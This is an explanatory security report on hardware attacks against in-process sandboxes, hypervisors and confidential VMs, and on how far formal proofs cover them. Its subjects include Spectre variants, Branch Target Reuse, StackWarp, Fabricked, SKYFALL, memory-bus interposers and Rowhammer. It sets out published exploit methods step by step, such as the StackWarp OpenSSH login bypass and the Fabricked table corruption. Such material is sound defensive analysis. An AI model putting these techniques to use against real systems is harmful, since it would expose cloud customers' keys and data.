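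The attack makes up the difference by amplification. It arranges memory accesses so that one cached line causes many later reads to be slow, and then repeats the whole procedure. Suppose that each round adds d to the timing difference between a secret 0 and a secret 1. After R rounds the difference is R × d. If the clock has a standard deviation of σ and its errors are independent, combining n measurements reduces the error to roughly σ / √n. The attacker can read the bit reliably if

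R × d ≫ σ / √n

A coarser clock increases σ, but the attacker can compensate by increasing R, so no finite σ prevents the attack, though it does slow it down. Used alone, the cache technique behind the attack stopped working at a timing difference of about 0.4 milliseconds because interrupts disturbed the cache. The 2026 attack sets up the cache again in every round, so an interrupt disrupts only one round. On the production system, the median difference was 1.17 milliseconds, and 5 to 40 measurements per bit were enough.

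Schwarzl and colleagues conclude that nobody can prevent remote timing if an attacker can connect to outside computers. A service could forbid such connections, but most Workers are written to answer requests and fetch data from elsewhere.

Dynamic Process Isolation missed the attack partly because it isolated a suspicious script only after the script had finished. One type of Cloudflare Worker, meant for long-lived tasks such as chat rooms, has a processor-time limit that restarts with each incoming message. The researchers kept one of these Workers running for from 5 to more than 20 hours, long enough to finish the leak before the system could isolate the script.

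The detector also divided the number of mispredicted branches by a measure of the script's general activity. The attack's constant messages to the remote clock raised that measure, so the ratio fell below the alarm threshold and the attack looked like an ordinary Worker that communicated a lot.

The researchers call both problems fundamental limits of the detection approach. This seems too strong for the late isolation, since a system can check a script while it runs. It is fair for the ratio, because an attacker who writes the script can add harmless activity until any fixed ratio looks normal. Cloudflare says it found no sign of anyone exploiting the flaw over the last three years, but this is only modest evidence that nobody tried, since its detector missed this attack.

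### What Cloudflare changed

The attack used speculative type confusion to make the processor follow an attacker-chosen 64-bit pointer, which can refer to any address in the process. Cloudflare has since adopted the V8 Sandbox, which replaces many of these pointers with shorter offsets. A 33-bit offset can reach at most 8 GiB from its starting point, whatever its value. In the researchers' local tests, this limit stopped the gadget from working.

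*The V8 Sandbox*, a talk by its developers, presents the sandbox as an alternative to verifying V8's entire optimising compiler. The compiler will still have bugs, but the sandbox limits the memory they can affect. However, many kinds of V8 object still contain full pointers, and an attacker might build a gadget from one of those.

In September 2025, Cloudflare also deployed memory protection keys. With this hardware feature, software gives each page of memory a key number, and the processor refuses access unless the running thread has permission for that key. A process can use at most 15 keys, and V8 needs a few, which leaves about 12. If Cloudflare assigned these keys at random, the hardware would block about 92% of attempts (11 in 12), because the victim's heap would have a different key from the attacker's.

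Combining memory keys with the V8 Sandbox is meant to close the remaining gap. Cloudflare assigns keys in rotation so that no two sandboxes within 32 GiB of each other share a key. An attacker limited to 8 GiB offsets can then reach only memory with other keys. An attacker who found a gadget with a full pointer could still target a distant heap that has the same key as the attacker's own sandbox.

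Protection keys help only if the processor checks them before passing the data to later instructions. Meltdown worked because some processors didn't do this for the kernel's permission bit. An attacker who can run arbitrary machine code could also change the register that grants permission.

Cloudflare improved its detector to handle scripts that run for a long time or communicate heavily. It is also investigating whether the pattern of clock-like messages could reveal an attack. Schwarzl and Pedersen acknowledge that neither the V8 Sandbox nor protection keys defend completely against Spectre.

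Another approach is to keep secrets out of the shared process. Schwarzl and colleagues describe LeakLess, which stores passwords and tokens in a separate process or machine and inserts them into outgoing requests when needed. Developers have to mark what is secret, and the system is less useful if the customer's own code must work with the secret. But it protects the marked data even against gadgets that nobody has found yet, which the V8 Sandbox can't guarantee.

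### Branch Target Reuse

JIT compilers delete machine code they no longer need and reuse its memory for new code. The processor always ends up executing the new instructions, but its branch predictor may still hold the old code's starting address. In September 2026, *Branch Target Reuse*, a paper from the VUSec security research group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, showed how to exploit this.

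The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker gets the JIT compiler to produce program A and runs it, so the predictor learns the address of A's first instruction.
2. The attacker gets the system to delete A and place program B in some of the same memory.
3. The indirect jump that used to lead to A runs again, and the predictor supplies A's old starting address, which is now somewhere inside B.
4. The processor speculatively executes B from that point until it learns the correct destination.

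Execution may start after a check or mask that B needs for safety, or in the middle of an instruction. Because x86 instructions vary in length, the bytes of a constant chosen by the attacker can run as different instructions if execution starts there. B can still be a correct and harmless program that a verifier would be right to accept.

VUSec studied three systems. Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR* reports how their developers responded.

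| System | What VUSec showed | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linux, classic BPF | Two complete exploits on Intel processors | The kernel discards indirect-branch predictions before it reuses the memory of an earlier BPF program |
| SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript and WebAssembly engine in Firefox | A partial attack, with an estimated leak of tens of bytes per second | Mozilla considered discarding predictions but gave priority to isolating websites from each other |
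| GraalVM, Oracle's engine for running several programming languages | A speculative jump past a mask, but the engine's own activity erased the predictions too early to leak data | Oracle randomises where the engine places its code |

The Linux exploits attack the kernel using the same small filter programs as the Training Solo attacks described earlier. Browsers and container systems use such filters for sandboxing. Linuxiac notes that blocking ordinary users from the newer eBPF facility doesn't stop the exploits, because these filters use the older, classic form of BPF.

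VUSec's exploit leaks 8 bytes per second. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives expected rates of 5.7 and 5.4 KB per second on two Intel processor cores, but the researchers' own figure for their working exploit is the better guide. The exploit still found the hash of the administrator's password, because it follows pointers through the kernel's data and reads only what it needs. According to IlSoftware.it's *Spectre colpisce ancora Linux*, this took three minutes on average on one core, enough time to read about 1,440 bytes, and five minutes on the other.

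Linux has an optional defence called constant blinding, which disguises the constants in BPF programs so that attackers can't use them to choose bytes of the compiled code. VUSec bypassed it by hiding instructions in jump offsets instead.

The tested processors from Intel, AMD and Arm all kept outdated predictions, but VUSec demonstrated complete attacks only on Intel. The manufacturers said software should use the barriers they already provide. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-64508* (2026) reproduces the Linux announcement of a fix on 25 July, two months before VUSec published the attack. On x86, the fix uses the IBPB barrier. Training Solo had exposed flaws in IBPB on some Intel processors, so the fix depends on Intel's corrections to it. Oracle's randomisation makes an address less likely to be reused, but it doesn't remove the old predictions.

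### What a proof about a JIT compiler covers

*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine and a theorem about its compiled binaries for RISC-V and x86-64. The theorem states that for every JavaScript program, command line and file system, in each state the engine can reach, it either has exited normally or has a valid next step. In the model, a process that executes an illegal instruction or accesses memory without permission has no next step, so the theorem means that the engine never crashes in these ways. The theorem also covers all the machine code that the JIT compiler generates during execution.

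Under one researcher's guidance, AI agents wrote the engine and its proofs in four weeks, producing 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines in Lean, a proof assistant. Lean checks every step of the proofs, so the main question is whether the definitions describe the real machine correctly. Outsiders can't judge this yet because the proofs are not public.

After software writes new instructions to memory, a processor can still execute old ones from its instruction cache. Most proofs leave this out, but SafeJIT's model forbids the engine to run newly written code until it has flushed that cache. The model has no branch predictor, however, so it does not cover Branch Target Reuse, which exploits outdated predictions even after the instructions are up to date.

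SafeJIT happens to avoid the attack that VUSec described, because it never frees the machine code it generates. But its code checks types with conditional branches, for example before using a value as an array. A processor can mispredict such a branch, and the theorem covers only completed instructions, so it doesn't rule out the speculative type confusion that might follow.

The proof is still valuable because ordinary software bugs are the more common danger. According to figures Ebner cites, every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in the process that displays web pages, and V8 bugs accounted for 60% of these. Nobody has reported comparable numbers of real attacks that use Spectre.

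A theorem about speculation needs a different form. Write s ≈ t if two starting states agree on everything the sandboxed program P may read, and let d be a sequence of guesses by the processor. The sandbox leaks nothing from outside if, for all such s and t and every d,

trace(P, s, d) = trace(P, t, d)

This condition resembles the speculative condition for cryptographic code in the previous section, except that P may reveal its own data, since the attacker wrote P. The function h violates the condition because, if d makes both checks appear to pass, the address of h's last read depends on a byte that h has no permission to read.

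The theorem's strength depends on which guesses d may contain. If d contains only guesses about conditional branches, a system could satisfy the theorem and still be open to Branch Target Reuse. *SpecIBT* (2026) offers a formally verified protection against speculative hijacking of indirect jumps and returns. A sandbox needs this kind of protection as well as protection for its conditional branches.

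Compilers can also insert protection without a complete proof. Oldani, Blair and colleagues (2025) built Monocle, which makes a JIT compiler add access checks that still work during speculation, even when the processor mispredicts an ordinary branch. The GraalVM experiment shows a general weakness of masks, since a speculative jump that lands after the mask avoids it.

Swivel, a WebAssembly compiler that Narayan and colleagues presented in 2021, addresses this problem by dividing programs into blocks of straight-line code. Each block masks its own memory accesses, and Swivel restricts speculative jumps to the beginnings of blocks. Its randomised versions slowed standard benchmarks by up to about 10%. The versions designed to eliminate the attacks slowed the benchmarks by 3.3% to 240.2%, depending on the program and the hardware. Swivel has no machine-checked theorem like SafeJIT's, so its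 security depends on the argument for its design and on how well the hardware enforces the restrictions on speculative jumps.

### Why browsers moved to separate processes

Browser makers faced the same problem as Cloudflare, because a malicious page can run JavaScript beside data from other sites. They first made clocks less precise. Schwarzl and colleagues recount that Google then gave up on protecting sites within one process. Chrome now gives each origin (roughly, each website) its own process. Firefox has not yet fully deployed this separation, and VUSec notes that other tabs can therefore share an address space with an attacker's page.

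A separate process protects data more fundamentally than a check in the code, because the attacker's page tables don't map another site's memory. A mispredicted branch in the attacker's own code therefore can't read it. The attacker must cause a misprediction in the kernel or the other process, which is harder, though Training Solo did both on some processors. Process isolation doesn't help against untrusted programs that run inside the kernel, such as the BPF filters, because the kernel's address space contains everyone's data.

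The browser makers' conclusion is right for most operators. Cloudflare has a strong reason to share processes because it serves tens of thousands of customers on each machine, but someone who needs to confine a few untrusted programs can give each its own process with little overhead. They should use in-process sandboxes only for code whose address space contains no secrets.

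## Virtual machines and encrypted virtual machines

Operators who don't want to rely on checks inside a shared process often put untrusted code in a virtual machine (VM) under the control of a hypervisor. Cloud providers run many customers' VMs on one server, which creates two threats. A customer may use a VM (the guest) to attack the server (the host) or other customers' VMs, or an attacker who controls the host may try to get its guests' data. The attacker in control of the host might be the provider, a dishonest administrator or someone who has broken into the server.

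An ordinary VM has no protection against its host, because the hypervisor can read all of its memory. A confidential VM is meant to provide that protection by having the processor encrypt the VM's memory and restrict access to it, even for the hypervisor. Attacks on confidential VMs usually assume that the attacker already fully controls the server's software. These attacks would be pointless against an ordinary VM, because such an attacker could already read its data.

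### A guest that attacks its host

VMScape is a Spectre variant 2 attack by a guest on its host. The attacker needs only to control an ordinary VM, which anyone can rent. Graf, Rüegge and colleagues at ETH Zurich published it in September 2025.

The attack targets the usual way of running VMs on Linux. KVM, a hypervisor built into the host's kernel, starts and stops the guest. QEMU, an ordinary user program on the host, emulates the guest's disks and other devices. Processor makers had already isolated the branch predictors so that a guest couldn't steer predictions in the host's kernel. According to the researchers' abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)* (2025), this isolation was incomplete on AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake processors, where a guest could still control the predicted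 destinations of indirect branches in the host's user programs, including QEMU.

On a Zen 4 machine, the researchers read the memory of an unmodified QEMU process at 32 bytes per second and found disk-encryption keys in it. At this rate, reading a 256-bit key takes one second, and reading a gigabyte would take about a year. OODA Loop's *VMScape* reports that extracting the keys took about 18 minutes, so most of that time must go to preparation and searching.

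Linux prevents the attack with IBPB, the barrier that discards indirect-branch predictions. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel tracks whether a processor has run a potentially malicious guest and, if so, issues the barrier before that processor next returns to a user program. KVM handles many guest requests without involving QEMU, so the kernel doesn't need a barrier every time the guest stops. Graf and colleagues say this kind of selective flushing has little effect on performance in common cases. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) says existing defences on Intel processors can deal with the attack.

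The security company Kaspersky considers a real VMScape attack on modern servers unlikely, partly because the researchers confirmed that AMD's encryption of VM memory gives additional protection. That encryption helps only customers who use confidential VMs, and it covers the guest's memory but not any keys that QEMU itself holds. The barrier is more dependable than encryption because it removes the attacker's predictions.

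Other flaws can leak another virtual machine's data without a mispredicted branch. In November 2026, Google Cloud warned customers about three of them in Turin, AMD's fifth generation of EPYC server processors. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) identifies all three as Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of flaws in which the timing of instructions reveals data in the processor, such as in the first-level data cache. The attacker must run code on the same core as the victim.

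Google had already protected VMs from each other and the host from its guests, but a process inside a VM might still infer data from another process or from the guest's kernel. To prevent this, customers themselves have to install a patched kernel, then stop the VM and start it again. Rebooting from inside the VM isn't enough, because it doesn't supply the new processor information that the kernel needs to turn on its protection. As of 12 November, Debian had fixed the newest of the three flaws only in its unstable branch.

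AMD disclosed the other two flaws in July 2025 and said that Zen 5 processors, which include Turin, were not vulnerable to them. It corrected that statement more than a year later, so operators who had relied on it were misinformed about their hardware in the meantime. Neither company reports any real-world attacks, and Google rates the issue as medium severity.

### What a proof about a hypervisor covers

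VMScape and the Turin flaws don't depend on a mistake in the hypervisor's logic, so proving the hypervisor correct doesn't prevent them. SeKVM, a version of KVM for Arm processors, has one of the strongest proofs of this kind. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) moved the functions that control guests' memory and saved registers into a small core. Using the proof assistant Coq, they proved that this core keeps each guest's data confidential and intact even if an attacker takes over everything outside it, including Linux and QEMU on the host. Unlike the seL4 proofs, theirs cover multicore machines.

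The theorem is a form of noninterference. Its observation function (obs), like seL4's, covers stored data but not speculation or timing, so the theorem does not rule out VMScape or the Turin flaws.

SeKVM's design would still reduce the damage, because QEMU cannot access a guest's private memory. An attack that leaks all of QEMU's memory would reveal only QEMU's own data and whatever the guest has shared with its devices. A gadget in SeKVM's core would be far more serious, because the core controls every guest's memory.

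### How a confidential virtual machine works

AMD's technology for confidential VMs is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. According to *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), an SEV-SNP customer has to trust the processor hardware, its microcode, the firmware of a security co-processor on the same chip, and the software image that the customer supplies. The customer does not have to trust the hypervisor or the UEFI, the motherboard firmware that starts the machine (often still called the BIOS).

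The processor encrypts the guest's memory so the hypervisor can't read it. But the hypervisor could still overwrite or swap encrypted data without decrypting it. To prevent this, SEV-SNP also keeps a page-ownership table, the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which records the owner of each 4 KiB page of memory and what the owner may do with it. The hardware checks this table on every access to main memory.

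Customers also need to know that the provider started their software and not a modified copy. The co-processor, called the Platform Security Processor (PSP), provides evidence of this through attestation:

1. When the VM starts, the PSP calculates a hash of its initial software, known as the measurement. It stores the measurement in a protected page together with the VM's settings, such as whether the host may use debugging commands on it.
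2. The VM asks for an attestation report. The PSP puts the measurement and settings in the report and signs it with a key that AMD has certified.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value. If both are right, the customer sends the VM its secrets, for example the key to its disk.

AMD excludes some attacks from this protection. Researchers showed that a malicious hypervisor could spy on a guest through features that divide up the cache and monitor memory traffic. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* classes these side channels as out of scope. Confidential VMs therefore have a gap similar to the one in seL4's confidentiality proof, but the attacker is much stronger because a hypervisor can interrupt its guest after every instruction, using a technique called SEV-Step, and measure what has changed.

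Three attacks published in 2026 broke guarantees that AMD does claim to provide. None of them requires physical access to the server.

### StackWarp: moving the guest's stack pointer

Programs keep return addresses and local variables on a stack in memory, and a register called the stack pointer holds the address of the top of the stack. On x86-64, a push instruction normally stores eight bytes and lowers the pointer by eight. Calls and returns also change the pointer. These instructions are so common that processors have a stack engine, which keeps a running total of the changes so that later instructions don't have to wait for each one.

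*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz et al., 2026) identifies an undocumented control bit that turns AMD's stack engine on and off. With hyperthreading, the two threads running on a core share this bit. If one thread turns the engine off while the other is executing a push, the push stores its data, but its change to the stack pointer doesn't take effect until the engine is turned back on.

The attacker first runs push and pop instructions on the host to build up a chosen offset in the engine. The hypervisor then runs the guest on the same thread and turns the engine back on from the core's other thread. This shifts the guest's stack pointer by the chosen offset, up to 640 bytes. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and hyperthreading turned on, but doesn't need to read the guest's unencrypted memory.

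One demonstration recovered an RSA-2048 key from a signing service inside a confidential VM. To save time, many RSA programs calculate a signature separately modulo two secret primes, p and q, and then combine the results. The product N = p × q is public. If a fault spoils only the calculation modulo p, the correct signature S and the faulty signature Ŝ still agree modulo q. Their difference is then divisible by q but not by p, so

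gcd(S − Ŝ, N) = q

For example, let p = 5 and q = 7, so N = 35. If S is 17 and the fault changes it to 24, both numbers leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Their difference is 7, and the greatest common divisor of 7 and 35 is 7, which is q. The real attack needs only one usable faulty signature, and 49 of 100 attempts produced one. Each attempt took less than a tenth of a second.

In a second demonstration, Zhang and colleagues logged in to a guest through OpenSSH without the password. OpenSSH calls a function to look up the stored password hash. They moved the stack pointer by 32 bytes just before this function returned, so execution skipped the hash comparison and went straight to the code that uses the result of the whole password check. That code treats any nonzero value as success. The login worked in seven of ten attempts. Another attack, which starts from an ordinary user account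 inside the guest, gained administrator rights through sudo in 16 of 20 attempts. The last attack took over the guest's kernel in all ten attempts, but on a laptop processor that can't run confidential VMs.

StackWarp makes the processor run a program incorrectly rather than leaking the program's data. The attack on OpenSSH did not depend on a bug in OpenSSH, and a verified login program would have failed in the same way, because its proof would assume that a push moves the stack pointer. Hardware can catch some of these attacks with a shadow stack, a protected second copy of the return addresses. A shadow stack would not have stopped the sudo attack, which changes a value on the stack but not the return addresses.

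Zhang and colleagues reported the flaw to AMD in March 2025 and published it in January 2026. The Hacker News reports that AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025 and rated the flaw as medium, at 4.6 out of 10. TechRadar's *AMD CPU users beware* gives a score of 3.2, or low. Both publications stress that the attacker needs privileged control of the host. This is a good reason for most computer owners not to worry, but not for users of confidential VMs, who pay for protection against such an attacker. Operators who can't install the update can turn off hyperthreading.

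### Fabricked: a table that nobody filled in

Fabricked corrupts the page-ownership table before any confidential VM starts. It uses AMD's Infinity Fabric, the network inside the processor that carries requests between the cores, the PSP, main memory and devices. Routing rules determine where each request goes, and the UEFI sets some of them at every boot because they depend on which devices the machine contains.

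Schlüter and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the UEFI. The attack has four steps:

1. The modified UEFI skips two calls to the PSP that would have locked the routing rules.
2. The hypervisor changes the rules for devices so that they cover the part of main memory that holds the RMP, then asks the PSP to start SEV-SNP.
3. The PSP writes secure entries to the RMP, but the fabric sends the writes elsewhere. The PSP doesn't notice and reports success.
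4. The hypervisor restores the rules. The RMP still contains whatever the hypervisor put there beforehand, including permission for the hypervisor to change the table itself.

Two errors made this possible. The PSP didn't check that the rules were locked, and the fabric applied the device rules to all of the PSP's requests, even requests meant for main memory. The PSP's firmware built a map of memory and checked that the RMP was not in a region belonging to a device, but the map didn't account for the rules that the attacker had changed, so the check passed. A correctness proof for that firmware could have failed in the same way if it had relied on the same map.

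With control of the RMP, the hypervisor can turn on debugging for a running VM and then have the PSP decrypt its memory. The debugging bit is in an encrypted page, so the attacker can't set it to 1 directly. But the attacker can replace the ciphertext with any other value, which decrypts to unpredictable contents and gives the bit an even chance of being 1. The guest can't detect failed attempts. The expected number of attempts is two, and over 1,006 experiments the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds.

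Schlüter and colleagues also forged attestation. They started a harmless VM, copied its stored measurement, started a malicious VM and pasted the measurement into its protected page. Every time they tried this, the PSP signed a report containing the harmless VM's measurement.

The Fabricked attack became public in April 2026. Researchers tested it on a single Zen 5 server processor, but Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that AMD has issued patches for Zen 3 to Zen 5.

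In November, after the patches for Fabricked, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) described another attack on the table from ETH Zurich. Its discoverers say the attack, called Mior, is unrelated to the flaw behind Fabricked. Mior sends the PSP's writes to a graphics card that the attacker controls. The researchers think the PSP reads its entries back to check them, so they used a device that could return the expected values. Mior also needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS. Its debugging attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. AMD has a firmware update dated 12 August, but planned to give server makers the corresponding platform firmware only in December.

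Researchers have found further attacks on the PSP. In *RMPocalypse*, disclosed in 2025, the hypervisor left modified cache lines that could bypass the barrier protecting the RMP during set-up. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) changed the address mapping of the processor's internal devices and made the PSP write values chosen by the attacker. So many attacks in little more than a year suggest that the weakness is in the design, which lets untrusted firmware configure the routes that the PSP uses. Fixing each flaw separately is therefore unlikely to be enough.

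### SKYFALL: sampling what remains in the cache

SKYFALL leaks a guest's data without changing the guest's execution. Developed at ETH Zurich and Google, it builds on the Transient Scheduler Attacks behind the Turin flaws. An attacker who controls the hypervisor can use it without modifying the BIOS.

AMD's processors use a micro-tag, a short hash of the address, to predict which line in a set of the first-level data cache holds the requested data. They check the full address afterwards. Two different addresses can have the same micro-tag, in which case the processor briefly selects the wrong data. Earlier attacks used collisions between virtual addresses, the addresses that programs normally use. *SKYFALL* showed that the processor also calculates micro-tags for physical addresses and for its own internal memory. An attacker can therefore choose a virtual address that collides with data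 that no program can access.

The hypervisor gets the guest's data into the cache by deliberately making the VM fail to start. The processor loads part of the VM's saved state before the failure, then leaves this data behind because it skips the usual cleanup. The hypervisor then infers the data from the timing of its own instructions.

The team used this method to recover a VM's saved registers, and a disk-encryption key from a test VM whose kernel they had modified to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could use SEV-Step to stop an unmodified guest at the right instruction, which seems plausible given how precisely StackWarp controlled its victims. Constant-time code doesn't prevent this attack, because it reads the key itself rather than the addresses that depend on it. AMD's microcode update for SKYFALL is also dated 12 August, and server makers were due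 to receive platform firmware in November.

### Attacks on the memory bus

An attacker who can open the server can fit an interposer, a board that sits on the connection between processor and memory. All the data passing through it is encrypted, but the encryption in current servers has a weakness. The processor calculates the stored ciphertext c from a secret key k, the address a and the value v:

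c = E(k, a, v)

Nothing in this formula changes from one write to the next, so storing the same value at the same address twice gives the same ciphertext, and an observer can recognise the repetition. An old ciphertext also still decrypts correctly, so the processor can't detect whether the value it reads is the latest one. Designers left out this guarantee, called freshness, because it adds high overhead for large memories.

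WireTap and TEE.fail, two attacks from 2025, exploit repeated ciphertexts in encrypted memory. WireTap works on older DDR4 memory and TEE.fail on DDR5, which current servers use. The researchers compared ciphertexts with those of known values to recover the secret keys that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can forge a report for an unprotected machine.

TEE.fail also undermined the attestation of Nvidia GPUs. A confidential GPU receives data from a confidential VM over an encrypted connection. The researchers forged the VM's attestation without having to extract a key from the GPU, so a customer could have sent an AI workload to a system that only appeared to be protected.

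Battering RAM, also from 2025, exploits the lack of freshness checks. It works on DDR4 memory and affects both AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's older SGX technology. The interposer "silently redirects protected addresses to attacker-controlled locations", according to its discoverers (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker can then corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents.

DDR5's new command format blocks that trick, but The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a way around it. The DDRop interposer, which costs less than $200 to build, makes the memory module discard a write and suppresses the error signal, so the processor later reads the old value as current. On Intel TDX, the researchers dropped the writes that clear a new page table, so the table kept entries the attacker had prepared. This let the attacker's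 own VM read and change protected memory. The researchers also overwrote the measurement used for attestation. They demonstrated some of these results only in TDX's default mode.

Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attacks by saying that their products' threat models exclude physical attacks of this kind. That exclusion is reasonable for a customer who trusts the provider's building but worries about hackers or remote administrators, and much less reasonable for one who distrusts the provider itself, since the provider can open any server in its building. DDRop needs only brief access to the machine to insert the board, plus control of the machine's software.

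### What a valid attestation report establishes

A valid signature on an attestation report shows that someone used a certified key. Everything else the customer wants to conclude depends on the hardware and firmware working as designed.

| What the customer wants to conclude | Attacks that can make it false |
| --- | --- |
| A protected machine signed the report | WireTap, TEE.fail |
| The VM started from the expected software | Fabricked, Mior, DDRop, and forged reports made with a stolen key |
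| The host can't turn on debugging | Fabricked, Mior, DDRop |
| The VM executes its software correctly | StackWarp |
| Secrets sent to the VM stay inside it | SKYFALL, and all of the attacks above |

A remote customer would use attestation to check that a verified kernel is running. A correct measurement identifies the binary that the proof applies to, but it doesn't show that the machine satisfies the proof's assumptions. An attacker who can forge the measurement can also run a different binary, which the proof doesn't cover.

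Attestation reports include the versions of the security firmware and microcode, so customers can refuse machines without the latest patches. This protects against publicly known flaws as long as the signing key is still secret, but not against flaws that only the manufacturer and a few researchers know about. AMD learned about Fabricked in August 2025, eight months before the public did. Schlüter and colleagues point out that responsible disclosure is awkward for confidential VMs because cloud providers, who may be the attackers, must learn about a flaw before their customers do in order to install the patch.

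Confidential VMs are still worth using against an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, if the operator has installed current patches. Such an intruder can't simply read the guest's memory, and attacks like Fabricked also require modified motherboard firmware. But a customer who regards the machine's owner as the adversary shouldn't rely on attestation alone. For the most valuable secrets, that customer needs hardware in a place controlled by someone they trust.

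## Memory bit flips: Rowhammer on CPUs and GPUs

Rowhammer lets an ordinary program change the contents of memory just by reading its own data, whereas the attacks on the memory bus required someone to open the server and fit a board. Like StackWarp, Rowhammer causes a fault rather than leaking data.

### How reading one row changes another

Main memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as electrical charge in a tiny cell. The cells form rows, and the rows form banks. Before the processor can read from a row, the memory chip has to activate it by copying the whole row into a buffer. This drains the cells, so the chip writes the contents back. Charge also leaks over time, so the chip refreshes every row at a fixed interval, usually 64 milliseconds.

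Each activation of a DRAM row slightly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. If a program activates a row often enough before its neighbour's next refresh, a bit in the neighbour can flip. The problem has grown as manufacturers have packed cells closer together.

Seaborn and Dullien (2015), writing for Google's security research team Project Zero, explained how an ordinary program can cause these bit flips. The program alternates between two rows of the same bank, because repeated reads of a single row would come from the buffer without activating the row again. It also flushes the data from the processor's cache after each read, or most of the reads would never reach memory. Hammering the rows on both sides of the victim row worked best. They found bit flips in 15 of the 29 laptops they tested.

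Proofs about software rely on a rule for memory like the one below, where M[a ↦ v] stands for memory M after a program writes the value v to address a:

read(M[a ↦ v], b) = v if b = a, and read(M, b) otherwise

In such a model, reading never changes M, so an address keeps its value if nothing writes to it, however often a program reads the rows around it. A single bit flip caused by those reads violates this rule.

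### Code that changed after the check

Google's Native Client was a sandbox that ran untrusted machine code. Before the code ran, a checker examined it and accepted it only if it followed rules designed to keep it inside the sandbox. RockSalt, published in 2012, was a checker for the 32-bit x86 version of these rules with a machine-checked proof. The theorem has roughly this form:

check(c) = true ⟹ every run of c stays inside the sandbox

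Here c is the program's code, and a run is an execution in the processor model, where the code doesn't change after the check.

One of Native Client's rules restricted indirect jumps because, as in Branch Target Reuse, a jump into the middle of a harmless x86 instruction can run a forbidden one, such as a direct call to the operating system. Native Client divided code into 32-byte blocks, and no instruction could cross a block boundary. Before each indirect jump, the code had to round the destination down to the start of a block. This ensured that the checker had inspected every instruction the program might execute.

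Seaborn and Dullien filled the sandbox with 250 MB of approved jump sequences and hammered the memory that held them. A few bits of each jump instruction specify which register contains the destination. If one of those bits flips, the jump can use a different register, whose contents the program never rounded. The jump can then land in the middle of an instruction and run a forbidden one hidden there. Programs in Native Client could read their own code, so the exploit could check which bit had flipped. It could use about 13% of the possible flips, and after any other flip it continued hammering.

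The flip changed the code in memory after the checker had accepted it, so the processor is no longer guaranteed to run the code that was checked. The theorem still holds for the original code c, but it doesn't apply to the changed code c′ because check(c′) is false.

Seaborn and Dullien attacked Google's 64-bit checker, not RockSalt, but a proof of Google's checker would not have stopped the attack. They pointed out that Native Client assumed "memory locations don't change without being written to", and a proof would have needed the same assumption. Checking the code again before every jump would be slow, and a bit could still flip between the check and the jump.

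Google changed the checker to reject the x86 instruction that flushes a cache line. This blocked the easiest way to hammer memory but left the memory itself vulnerable. Seaborn and Dullien warned that ordinary reads in the right pattern might be enough to flip bits, even from JavaScript. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites several later attacks that compromised browsers this way.

### From one page-table entry to all of memory

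The 2015 study also included an exploit that gave an ordinary Linux program full control of the machine. Each entry in a page table contains the number of a physical page that the program may access. If a bit in that number flips, the entry points to a different page. The attacker wants it to point to one of the program's own page tables, because a program that can write to its page tables can give itself access to all of memory.

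Rowhammer flips tend to be repeatable, so the attacking program can first search its own memory for a cell that flips in a useful position. It then releases the page containing that cell, and the kernel will probably reuse the page for a page table. The program also maps the same file repeatedly, which makes the kernel create enough page tables to fill most of physical memory. Filling 3 GB took about three seconds on the test machine. If a flip then changes the page number in a page table entry, the new number is likely to point to one of the program's own page tables.

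This attack doesn't require a kernel bug, and Seaborn and Dullien expected that it could work on other operating systems. The kernel affects how easily an attacker can get a page table into a vulnerable row, but even seL4's proofs can't rule out the attack.

### Extra refreshes

Refreshing memory more often is a defence against Rowhammer, but it does not always prevent bit flips. On one laptop, Seaborn and Dullien needed less than five minutes to cause a flip. After a firmware update that had probably raised the refresh rate, they needed almost 40 minutes. They also cite earlier measurements in which some memory modules still flipped when refreshed every 32 milliseconds, twice as often as usual.

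Refreshing only the rows at risk has less overhead than refreshing every row more often. Memory chips since DDR4 have included Target Row Refresh (TRR), which looks for frequently activated rows and gives their neighbours an extra refresh, but it can track only a limited number of rows. In 2020, the TRRespass attack accessed enough decoy rows that the tracker missed the rows next to the victim row. In 2022, Blacksmith improved on this by accessing the decoys less often than the rows next to the victim. It caused up to 550,000 bit flips per gigabyte of DDR4 memory.

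DDR5 memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer. According to Lin, Qu and colleagues, ZenHammer (2024) and Phoenix (disclosed in 2025) used similar uneven patterns to flip bits in DDR5, which also has error correction inside the chip. TRR still makes attacks harder, but operators shouldn't rely on it to prevent them.

Another proposal, called PARA, needs no tracker. Whenever a program activates a row, the hardware refreshes the row's neighbours with a small probability p. The chance that an attacker gets through n activations without triggering a refresh is

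(1 − p)ⁿ

If a bit flips after 12,300 activations and p is 1 in 1,000, the chance that none of those activations triggers an extra refresh is about 5 in a million. This may be too high, because an attacker can make many attempts. Doubling p roughly squares the chance, to about 2 in 100 billion, but also doubles the number of extra refreshes.

### Error correction and row counting

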